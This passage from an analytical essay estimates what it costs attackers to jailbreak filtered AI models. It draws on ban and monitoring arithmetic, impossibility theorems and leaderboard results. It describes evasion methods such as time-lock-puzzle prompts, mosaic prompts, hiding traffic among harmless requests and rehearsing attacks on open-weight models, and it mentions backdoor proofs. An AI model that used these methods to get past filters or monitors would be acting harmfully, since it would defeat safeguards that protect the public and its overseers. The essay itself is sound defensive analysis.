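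The plan relies on a would-be bioterrorist needing a lot of help. In the worked example, experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and the monitors put a skilled attacker's request in that group just 5% of the time. If the attacker needs 100 answers, the chance of getting them all without being caught is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

That result depends on whether the attacker can continue after the first detection. An attacker who could open a new account after each ban and carry on from the same point would lose about five accounts over 100 requests, or $25 at $5 per account. The plan works only if catching someone once stops them for good, so it needs passport checks and police as well as monitors.

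The number of requests matters just as much. An attacker who needed only 20 answers would escape detection 36% of the time, and one who needed five would escape 77% of the time. Greenblatt and Shlegeris doubt that so few answers would help much with a biological weapon, but admit that others may disagree. Their calculation treats each request as a separate chance of detection, but a jailbreak that fooled all the monitors would fool them every time. The plan relies on banning attackers before they can make enough attempts to find one.

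If 200 attackers each had a 0.6% chance of escape, the chance that at least one would get through would be about 70%. Redwood Research suggests that if more than three FBI investigations are open at once, the developer should shut the biology model down or make the monitoring much more reliable. It also suggests pausing accounts that are waiting for human review, which would deal with slow bans.

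The two researchers accepted far more misuse for cybercrime. They thought that keeping damage below $100 million might only require limiting harmful requests to 100,000, because AI would mainly make hackers' labour cheaper. That estimate is out of date, because a single answer from a model such as GPT-6 Astra may now do serious damage. They also thought a developer might be unable to require identity checks for everyone who uses its main model.

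### Who else gets banned

A strict rule costs an attacker more, but it also bans more honest users. Suppose a developer bans new accounts that raise three flags in their first 100 requests. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of ordinary requests at random, this rule would ban about one honest account in 50,000. But some honest users set off the filter far more often than others. A virologist whose work sets it off 5% of the time would have an 88% chance of losing the account. Under the looser rule of 50 flags, with no time limit, the same person would keep the account for about 1,000 requests.

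Checking credentials could help. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes sorting a model's outputs into categories and releasing the sensitive ones only to users with the right credentials. The virologist could then ask about viruses without raising flags, though stolen credentials would become more valuable.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and reversed 42,000 bans. That is about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans. The 0.4% figure probably understates the error rate, because some wrongly banned users will switch to a competitor instead of appealing. Resellers have little reason to appeal, so the 11% figure doesn't give the overall error rate either.

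Business accounts are harder to handle because thousands of people may share one. If 1,000 employees each send 100 requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.05% produces 50 flags a day, enough to close the account in the example on its first day. In a forum post, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an agricultural company says its whole organisation lost access, including the administrators who needed to see its bills. The company didn't know why and wondered whether questions about fertiliser were to blame. The post gives only the customer's side, but it illustrates the damage a mistaken ban can do.

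A developer could instead ban accounts by the share of requests flagged, which would spare large customers, but an attacker could then hide the search among harmless requests. To bring the flagged share down from 50% to 0.5%, the attacker would need to send 66 million requests, which would cost $33,000 if each cost as little as AISI's. Cheaper compute would reduce this cost if the developer lowered its prices. One of the resellers that Anthropic investigated already mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests to make detection harder. The developer could do better by asking business customers to pass on a separate identifier for each of their users, though this relies on the customers' honesty.

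Monitoring also requires somebody to read what users write. Redwood Research acknowledges that privacy could prevent this on a developer's main product. It proposes removing some personal details before review and telling users plainly that requests to powerful models aren't private. Some business contracts bar the developer from keeping any record of requests. A filter can still block these requests as they arrive, and the developer could keep a count of flags if the terms allow it. But human reviewers would have nothing to read, and nobody could search past requests for jailbreaks the filter missed.

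Identity checks raise a separate privacy problem because somebody has to hold the documents. Anthropic leaves the images with Persona, the company that runs its checks, and can look at them when it reviews an appeal. Users may also fear what the check will reveal. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (October 2026) reported complaints from people who lost their accounts after submitting Russian documents. Anthropic bans accounts created in countries it doesn't support, which gives harmless users there a reason to go to resellers, where their traffic makes attackers harder to pick out.

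### Searching somewhere else

The calculations above assume that the attacker searches on the developer's system. The attacker could instead practice on a private copy of an open-weight model, where nobody counts flags. If that cut the attempts on the real target from 660,000 to 6,600, the attacker would need only 66 accounts, costing $330. Falling compute prices would then matter a great deal, because the attacker would be using compute in place of accounts.

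The attacker doesn't have the developer's filter and must practise on an imitation, so one of the largest uncertainties in estimating the cost is how often an attack that works on the imitation also works on the real filter. AISI's team had months to prepare and still needed hundreds of thousands of queries to the real filters. A developer can measure the risk before release, as Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend. In their test, outside experts receive a description of the defences, practise on open-weight models, and then try to make about 50 varied bioterrorism requests without a very high chance of detection.

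An attacker who buys a jailbreak doesn't have to search for one. If finding a jailbreak costs $33,000 in accounts, a seller with 33 customers could recover the money by charging $1,000 each, and each customer would need only an account or two. Selling it widely makes the developer more likely to find out. Redwood Research suggests an automatic system that reads jailbreak forums, tests what it finds and produces new training examples for the filter. A person would approve each change so that attackers can't feed the system misleading material. Such a system would miss a jailbreak sold privately to a few buyers.

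Some attackers may not need a hosted model, because a ban denies them only the abilities they can't get from an open-weight one. Lawfare describes freely available open-weight models as extremely useful for running several kinds of cyberattack. In one independent evaluation, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models of the time on structured cybersecurity tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

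## Checking what theory rules out for any filter

The account costs above matter only if an attacker who keeps searching can eventually find a jailbreak. Several theorems prove that no model or filter of a certain kind can be perfect, which seems to guarantee that the attacker will succeed. But the theorems rely on very different assumptions, and most don't establish how much the attacker would have to spend.

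### Prompts that bring out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a model with no filter around it. They proved that if the model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt can make the bad behaviour likely, and that longer prompts can make it likelier still. The proof requires the model to mix good and bad behaviour in a particular way:

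P = *α* P₋ + (1 − *α*) P₊

Here P₋ is a text generator that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and *α* is the weight on P₋ before any prompt. Any model can be split this way, but the condition is demanding because P₋ must behave badly after any prompt and its text must stay distinguishable from P₊'s. Specifically, each new sentence from P₋ must be more probable under P₋ than under P₊, by a factor whose logarithm averages more than some fixed *β*, however long the text already is.

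The proof works by updating odds. A language model continues the text it receives, so a prompt that P₋ would probably have written shifts weight towards P₋. Each sentence drawn from P₋ multiplies the odds by about e^*β*. The prompt therefore needs at most

(1/*β*)(log 1/*α* + log 1/*ε* + log 4)

sentences, where *ε* sets how closely the model must match the bad generator. If *α* is one in a billion and *β* is 7, three sentences bring the odds to about even. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only one sentence. So would a defence that generates 1,000 answers and shows the user the best-behaved one, although the developer would have to pay for all 1,000. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model trained to behave well, about three sentences were in fact enough.

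The experiments tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which a model can display in a sentence, so the result may be less bad for the defender than it looks. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, whereas useful help with a weapon would take many. The attacker also needs text from P₋, which nobody knows how to extract from a model. Wolf and colleagues imitated P₋ with a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly, and a customer of a hosted model would have to find another way. Many-shot jailbreaking, which works in a similar way, needed 256 examples on Claude 2.0.

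Developers have at least two defences that the theorem leaves out. They can cap prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues accept might work in theory. They can also add a filter, which should recognise these prompts fairly easily because they consist of overtly bad text. The theorem doesn't apply if the bad behaviour has zero probability, as with the requests that would put a ceiling on ASR@N.

### Meanings that a filter cannot check

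*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a filter could ever reliably judge what a text means. It starts with programs, where harm depends on what the program does when run. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general method for deciding what a program will do. If a checker could always determine whether a program will ever do something harmful, it could be given a program that first runs an unrelated calculation and does the harmful thing only if that calculation finishes. The checker's answer would reveal whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every calculation.

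Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory, inputs and outputs. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out exactly when an output filter can be perfect, meaning that it makes no mistakes. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists only if some algorithm can decide which texts break the policy. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists because the forbidden texts form a finite list, though writing that list down may be impossible in practice.

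Amer and colleagues also show that an impossibility theorem of this kind sets no minimum error rate. A finite set of texts can cover all but a small fraction *δ* of what a model normally produces. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set never passes a forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks a permitted one with a probability below *δ*. Such a filter exists for every policy and every *δ*, although for some policies no general method can construct it.

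Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does apply to outputs of limited length. It starts from the principle that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded if the recipient can decode it. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. A model that follows instructions well could apply that code, so a filter that sees only the output can't determine whether a seemingly innocent answer encodes a forbidden one. To apply the principle consistently, the filter would have to permit everything or nothing.

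In practice, an attacker doesn't know the forbidden answer in advance, so they can't choose a code that disguises it as a soup recipe. An ordinary cipher produces gibberish, which a filter can block. The attacker also has to describe the code to the model, and that description is visible to a filter that checks prompts and answers together, as Anthropic's newer ones do. Glukhov and colleagues say their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

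Even a filter that judged each answer perfectly on its own would miss some attacks. An attacker can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. Ransomware, for example, can consist of functions that are each harmless alone. In the extreme case, a filter permits only two different outputs, and the attacker extracts a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, an answer of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests, or 320 days under a cap of 50 requests a day.

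The attacker must also know how the pieces fit together. A model that prints single letters can in a sense produce any forbidden document, but only for someone who already has a copy. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect a mosaic spread across several, but batch-level monitoring might if the developer can link the conversations. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

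### Hiding a request in a time-lock puzzle

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a harmful request can look entirely ordinary to a filter that uses much less computation than the model it guards. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, however many machines work on it.

In the original 1996 design, the maker multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solver has to square *r*, divide by *n* and keep the remainder, then do the same to the result, *t* times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra machines don't help. The maker has a shortcut, because squaring *t* times means raising *r* to the power 2^*t*, and anyone who knows *p* and *q* can replace that exponent with its remainder after division by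 (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

A toy version has *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so *n* is 77. The solver squares repeatedly modulo 77, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets the same answer from 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, *t* can be enormous, but the maker's work hardly grows. Nobody has proved that the solver has no shortcut, though decades of experience suggest there is none. Quantum algorithms would break this design, and cryptographers have since proposed others that may resist them.

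Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. With some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. Language models use random bits to choose their words, so the attacker can feed these bits to a model that writes harmless prompts, and the resulting prompt reads like any other. The guarded model recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can hardly do better than guess which prompts contain a hidden request.

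The proof works only if the filter is much weaker than the model. If the model can run for *t* steps, the theorem covers filters whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε*, for some *ε* below one. As a rough illustration, if *ε* were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a million steps, but not one that takes a tenth as many steps as the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) likewise state the result for filters "substantially cheaper than the model".

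The theorem also concerns a model that the researchers designed for the proof. Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, thieves stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. In a later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) add that an outside body imposing a filter would need it to work on every model, so one exception is enough to rule out a universal filter. The result matters less to a developer guarding a single model that nobody trained to look for puzzles hidden in ordinary prompts.

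Simpler disguises can exploit the same gap in compute. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a follow-up in which researchers used a basic cipher to get requests past the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The headline's "always" overstates the theorem, which does not rule out filters with more compute or access to the model's internals.

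Ball and colleagues have a separate result for output filters, which receive both the prompt and the answer and may use more compute than the model. For any model, they construct another whose answers contain hidden harm but look the same as the original's to every efficient filter. The construction relies on a measure of harm that takes far longer to evaluate than the filter can run. They point out that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is easy to build. Their example of harm that is hard to recognise is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

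Instructions for making a weapon are different, because someone must be able to read and follow them. An attacker could in principle receive the instructions locked in a puzzle and solve it on their own hardware. This is the one case in these theorems where the attacker's compute matters, since the attacker would have to use more compute on the answer than the filter did. But the model would have to lock the instructions first, and a developer has no reason to train it to do that.

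### Imperfect but not necessarily cheap to break

These theorems support the claim that defences never reduce an attacker's chance of success to zero, but they don't establish how much a success costs. Suppose one imperfect system fails once in 100,000 attempts and another fails once in a trillion. At $0.0005 per attempt, roughly what AISI's search cost, the average success would cost about $50 against the first system and $500 million against the second, excluding the cost of any accounts. If attempts became ten times cheaper, a success against the second system would still cost about $50 million.

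Some of the theorems imply attacks that take little effort in the settings they describe. Wolf and colleagues' prompts can be a few sentences long, and a time-lock puzzle takes little work to make. Experiments are needed to find out whether a deployed system fits the assumptions closely enough to be equally easy to break.

More recent impossibility results also leave open how much compute an attack needs. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (May 2026) proves that one set of model parameters cannot exactly meet one requirement for harmful inputs and a different one for harmless inputs. The proof treats inputs as points in a continuous space and the model as a very smooth function whose values in one small region determine its values everywhere. A model that exactly meets the first requirement therefore cannot meet the second. But the proof doesn't exclude a model that comes within a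 billionth of both, which would be good enough in practice. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) also assumes continuity, and proves that no defence wrapped around a model can remove every failure while preserving the model's usefulness.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) provides more concrete evidence from three toxic-language classifiers that its authors trained. It proves that, in every configuration tested, the region of harmful inputs contained at least one point that the classifier would wrongly pass. It doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need to find text that corresponds to such a point.

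### Filters that avoid the assumptions

Ball and colleagues' theorem concerns filters outside the model, so it doesn't cover a detector that reads internal signals, such as the probe in Anthropic's final system. A model that unlocks a hidden request presumably has to represent it internally to answer it, and a detector might find it there. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues more generally for such detectors, since external filters have no access to what happens inside the model. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a filter that can use the guarded model itself to judge each prompt before the model answers. Such a filter has the model's abilities but not necessarily its running time, and it still couldn't solve a long puzzle if it had to judge quickly.

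Internal detectors have theoretical limits too. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) recounts a proof by Christiano and colleagues that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, some classes of model are impossible to defend against hidden backdoors. The proof assumes that someone deliberately engineers the backdoor, so a natural objection is that it doesn't apply to ordinary training. The paper suggests that safety training might produce a similar effect by itself, but the proof doesn't establish this hypothesis.

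A developer can also refuse anything that the filter can't read. This stops ciphers, but it also blocks programmers and others who have honest reasons to send encoded data. It doesn't stop time-lock prompts, because they look like ordinary text. The strictest version would permit only prompts and answers that somebody had checked in advance. Glukhov and colleagues observe that the model would then work like a large lookup table. Amer and colleagues add that blocking more isn't automatically safer, since a blocked answer might have contained a warning or a remedy that somebody needed.

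The most direct reply to Ball and colleagues is to give the filter more compute. They conclude that developers must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Matching the model's compute on every request would roughly double the cost of running the model, whereas Anthropic's final system adds less than 1%. A two-stage filter would cost less, but its first stage wouldn't flag a time-lock prompt. A developer could instead run a full-strength check on a random 1% of exchanges. An attacker who used a hidden method 100 times would then have a 63% chance of facing at least one such check. That might get the account banned, but probably only after the attacker had received some answers.

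More compute may also do little for a badly designed filter. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) let filters make more and more queries before choosing an answer. The rate of harmful answers fell but levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. Dutt and colleagues take this as a sign of a lasting minimum level of harm. However, the filters and the grading relied heavily on keywords, so the minimum may reflect the limits of keyword matching more than the limits of filters with extra compute.

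## Comparing how fast attack and defence costs change

The theorems don't establish how much a jailbreak costs, and that cost will change over time. According to the argument from compute, it will eventually fall to a level a determined attacker can pay. In the simplest case, the attacker pays only for attempts, so a jailbreak costs the number of attempts needed multiplied by the price of each. If developers multiply the number of attempts needed by *R* every year and the price per attempt falls by a factor of *g*, the cost of a jailbreak changes by a factor of *R*/*g* each year. The prediction then holds only if *g* stays above *R*. No public study appears to measure both *R* and *g* for the same system, so comparing them requires combining several kinds of evidence.

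### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model, but needed more than seven hours on the later one and had to develop a new jailbreak, roughly a 40-fold rise in effort. The institute expects a novice would take far longer. Its testers work in partnership with the developers, so presumably, unlike ordinary attackers, they didn't have to replace banned accounts.

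Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that the speaker's team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biology and about ten minutes to jailbreak it for other kinds of harm. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

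More capable models weren't necessarily harder to break. In a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard test of ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences. *R* therefore depends largely on business decisions, and a company that stops investing in defences can't count on its next model being more robust.

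Results from 2026 show no sign of a second rise as large as the first. Another 40-fold rise from seven hours would have meant 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. The Decoder reported that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the attacks that AISI reported. These tests covered only cyberattacks, so they don't rule out a 40-fold rise in biology.

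OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automatic searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed $1.50 an hour. If experts could still find jailbreaks within hours, the searches probably missed some of what skilled people try. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI was changing the safeguards between rounds and may have done much of the searching later.

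### What a search cost in July 2026

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures an attacker's cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues broke publicly known jailbreaks down into 67 components, such as ways of framing a request, encoding it or following it up. These can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team worked in three stages. It first tested each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in a domain, the team tried it on 24 new requests. If it again worked on at least half, the team tested it on the domain's full set of 72 and applied its 75% standard for a universal jailbreak. The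 first stage alone took 240,000 attempts across the four models.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team calculated the headline average costs of $58 and $278 per jailbreak by dividing its spending by the number found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of those 63 may be variations on the same idea.

A second calculation allows for this. It assumes an attacker who tests combinations one at a time, drops the poor ones after eight attempts, makes about 100 attempts to confirm a promising one, and stops at the first success. The cost is then $102 to $206 per domain for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where random search found nothing on any model. The choice of method can change the estimate greatly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives an average cost of $24 for cyber on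 Grok 4.5, whereas the second method gives $206.

An attacker's cost also depends on the search procedure. Fully testing every combination would cost a median of $925 per domain on Grok 4.5 and $3,300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Quick screening lowers these medians to $164 and $393, roughly sixfold and eightfold reductions, with no change in the price of compute.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the calculation gives only a lower bound of $14,200. By the same 3/*n* rule as for requests that have never broken, 1,000 failures imply that fewer than about three in 1,000 such combinations would succeed. An attacker choosing at random would then have to test more than 300 on average, and $14,200 is the estimated cost of testing that many. The bound is the same for all 12 model-domain pairs in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It mainly reflects how many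 combinations the team tried, so ten times as many failures would have raised it to about $142,000 without any change in the models.

The bound also assumes that at least one of the toolkit's combinations is a universal jailbreak. If none is, an attacker could spend any amount on this search and never succeed. A different kind of attack, if it works, might cost much less than $14,200. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them across so many combinations and requests would have been too expensive, though they note that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

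GPT-5.5 shows how much this omission matters. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it, even with the expert's combinations, but AISI had already developed one in six hours. At an assumed $200 an hour, that much expert work costs $1,200. OpenAI updated the safeguards between the two tests, so the teams probably didn't attack the same system. But the results for GPT-5.6 show the same contrast, and together the two cases are good reason not to treat $14,200 as the minimum cost of a jailbreak.

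The public record for Fable 5 is better. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it, and that US government researchers who tested its safeguards considered them extremely strong. Anthropic had already added its filter against the Amazon researchers' narrow bypass when FAR.AI ran its test. Fortune (2026) reported that a cybersecurity executive who saw the Amazon research described it as not geared toward offensive purposes. The July results don't cover Anthropic's Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

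In FAR.AI's tests, the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that weaker developers could fix every vulnerability it found with defences that their competitors already use and describe publicly. Doing so might raise the cost of this kind of search on their models from hundreds of dollars to thousands in a single update. *R* can therefore jump when a company copies a known defence and then stay flat for a long time, which makes it hard to extrapolate.

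### Scaling attack and defence in small models

Costs measured on one date can't show what would happen if both sides spent more. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with models small enough to attack and retrain many times. Most were classifiers that sort texts into two groups, such as spam and legitimate email. The attacker added a short string to each text to make the model misclassify it. The defender responded with adversarial training, which means repeatedly attacking the model, adding the altered texts to its training data, and retraining it.

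Larger size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller.

Adversarial training helped models of every size, but for any given model, when the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker could keep the same 2% success rate by less than doubling its attack compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the attack compute needed grows as defence compute to the power 0.7. A defender who uses 100 times as much compute would then force the attacker to use only about 25 times as much.

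The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues raise the possibility that, if this trend continued in models larger than those they tested, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

Comparing how fast the two sides' compute must grow also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment has to use more compute for every text. In one test on spam, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute per text succeeded half the time. Adversarial training cut the success rate to under 10% using only as much compute as the attacker would need for ten texts, and the protection applied to all later texts.

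However, the protection depended on the attack. Training against GCG also helped against a weaker automated attack. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to slightly before it, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. A developer who has trained a model against one kind of attack may have to train it again when attackers find another.

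*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, from October 2026, uses the same experimental data to estimate how the compute needed for defence changes with model size. It fixes the attack at 128 steps of GCG and measures how much adversarial training is needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10%. Across eight models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, the defence compute needed for the spam task grew as *N*^0.60, where *N* is the number of parameters. The 95% range for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78.

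At an exponent of 0.60, defending a model ten times as large takes about four times as much compute. Its original training takes ten times as much, so defence compute as a share of training compute falls by 60%. This is why the share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The compute an attacker needs to run the same 128 steps rises roughly in proportion to model size, so it grows faster than the defender's in this experiment.

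The exponent is less certain than its range suggests. Howe and colleagues trained the smaller models for more rounds, which may have exaggerated the compute needed to defend them and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models, which all had the same number of rounds, give an estimate of 0.25, with a range from −0.37 to 0.87. Three other tasks gave estimates between 0.35 and 0.49. When the defender trained against random strings instead of GCG, no model got down to 10%, so more compute did not make up for training on a weaker attack.

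A small classifier is a better stand-in for a filter than for a whole model, since a filter is often a classifier. But the defender's task in these experiments is much easier than a real filter's. A 10% success rate would be disastrous for a filter like Anthropic's, in which bounty participants found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* also allows accuracy on ordinary texts to fall by up to two percentage points, while Anthropic's final system refused only 0.05% of traffic. The experiments do favour the attacker in one way, because GCG uses the target's internal calculations, which customers of a hosted model can't see. The studies are useful evidence that larger models can take relatively less compute to defend, but they can't be used to calculate *R* for a frontier system.

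### Longer reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use more compute each time the model answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI researchers let two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer without training them against the attacks. In one task, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a marked section of text in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. On most tasks with a clear right answer, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

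The main exception was requests for harmful help, which are the concern here. An automated attacker that kept rewording such requests often found a version that didn't clearly break the rules, and longer reasoning didn't lower its success rate. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but can't make an ambiguous law clear. This suggests that longer reasoning will help most where the developer can define exactly what to refuse. The researchers also tried attacks that get the model to think less, and suggested that attackers might trap it in long, unproductive reasoning.

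Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that longer reasoning also made smaller open-weight models more robust, but made them less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps, although Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract it or exploit a model that uses tools while it reasons. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training, so it may help the most vulnerable models least.

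Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't seem to have needed maximum reasoning to resist FAR.AI's attacks. Timm and colleagues ran both at a medium reasoning setting in the first stage and found nothing, although they expect models to be easier to jailbreak at lower settings. Longer reasoning is also an expensive defence, because the developer or its customers pay for it on every request, including harmless ones. Anthropic's final filter adds less than 1% to running costs, whereas doubling the length of every answer's reasoning could nearly double them.

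### Setting falling prices against rising effort

The strongest evidence for a large *g* is the falling price of AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a new filter multiplies the number of attempts a jailbreak needs by 40, and the price per attempt falls 13-fold a year. The price then has to fall 40-fold to cancel the filter's effect. That takes log 40 / log 13 = 1.44 years, or about 17 months. The result depends heavily on how fast the price falls:

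| Yearly fall in the price per attempt | Time to offset a 40-fold rise in attempts |
|---|---|
| 13-fold | 17 months |
| 3-fold | 3 years and 4 months |
| 1.5-fold | 9 years |
| None | Never |

In the first row, the developer makes one improvement and then stops. If the cost per attempt falls 13-fold a year, the developer would have to multiply the number of attempts needed by about 3.6 every six months to keep the cost of a jailbreak constant. AISI's comparison of two models showed a much larger increase over a period of that length, but if the developer then made no progress for 17 months, the attacker's costs would return to where they started.

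Applying this arithmetic to AISI's result could also be misleading, because AISI measured expert hours, not attempts, and experts' pay doesn't fall 13-fold a year. This difference would matter less if AI agents took over the experts' work. *Claudini* (2026) already describes automated research that discovered state-of-the-art algorithms for attacking language models.

Accounts may not get cheaper as computation does, either. In the earlier example, a search of 660,000 attempts cost $330 in queries and $33,000 in accounts. If a better filter multiplied the attempts by 40, the queries would cost $13,200 and the accounts $1.32 million. After 17 months of falling prices, the queries would cost $330 again, but the attacker would still need 264,000 accounts, 11 times as many as Anthropic linked to the three companies that copied Claude's answers.

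Epoch AI's estimate also concerns the price of a fixed level of ability, whereas an attacker often wants the newest model because it has the most dangerous abilities. If developers charge as much for each new flagship as for the last one, the price per attempt on the newest target won't fall. The estimate applies better to the models that attackers use to write and improve their prompts, although attackers would have to spend some of the savings upgrading those models as targets improve.

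Developers benefit from falling prices too. If a filter of a given quality becomes 13 times cheaper to run, the developer can run a much more powerful one for the same money. Automated searches for jailbreaks before release also become cheaper. Whether the attacker gains overall depends on which side makes better use of the extra compute, which benchmark prices don't measure.

An attacker who wants a particular ability may benefit from open-weight models sooner than from cheaper jailbreak attempts. The UK AI Security Institute cited external data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best proprietary models in late 2025. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, the attacker no longer needs to jailbreak a hosted one. The institute says strong safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap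 and widely available. If the cost of an attempt fell 13-fold a year, attempts would become only about 2.4 to 5.5 times cheaper over four to eight months. A 40-fold rise in the number of attempts needed would more than offset that, so the filter could still be expensive to break when an open-weight model made breaking it unnecessary.

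## Deciding how much to rely on post-training and filters

A filter that takes an expert 30 hours to break might be strong enough for one model and far too weak for another. To judge whether it is strong enough, a developer also has to estimate how many people would attack the model, how many would give up, and how much damage the rest would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through this estimate for a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level.

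### From hours of effort to expected harm

The attacker in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. The developer then pays a red team of skilled testers to get the answers from the protected model, and records after each hour how many requests each tester has completed. Answers earn partial credit based on how helpful they are compared with the unprotected model's.

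Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try.

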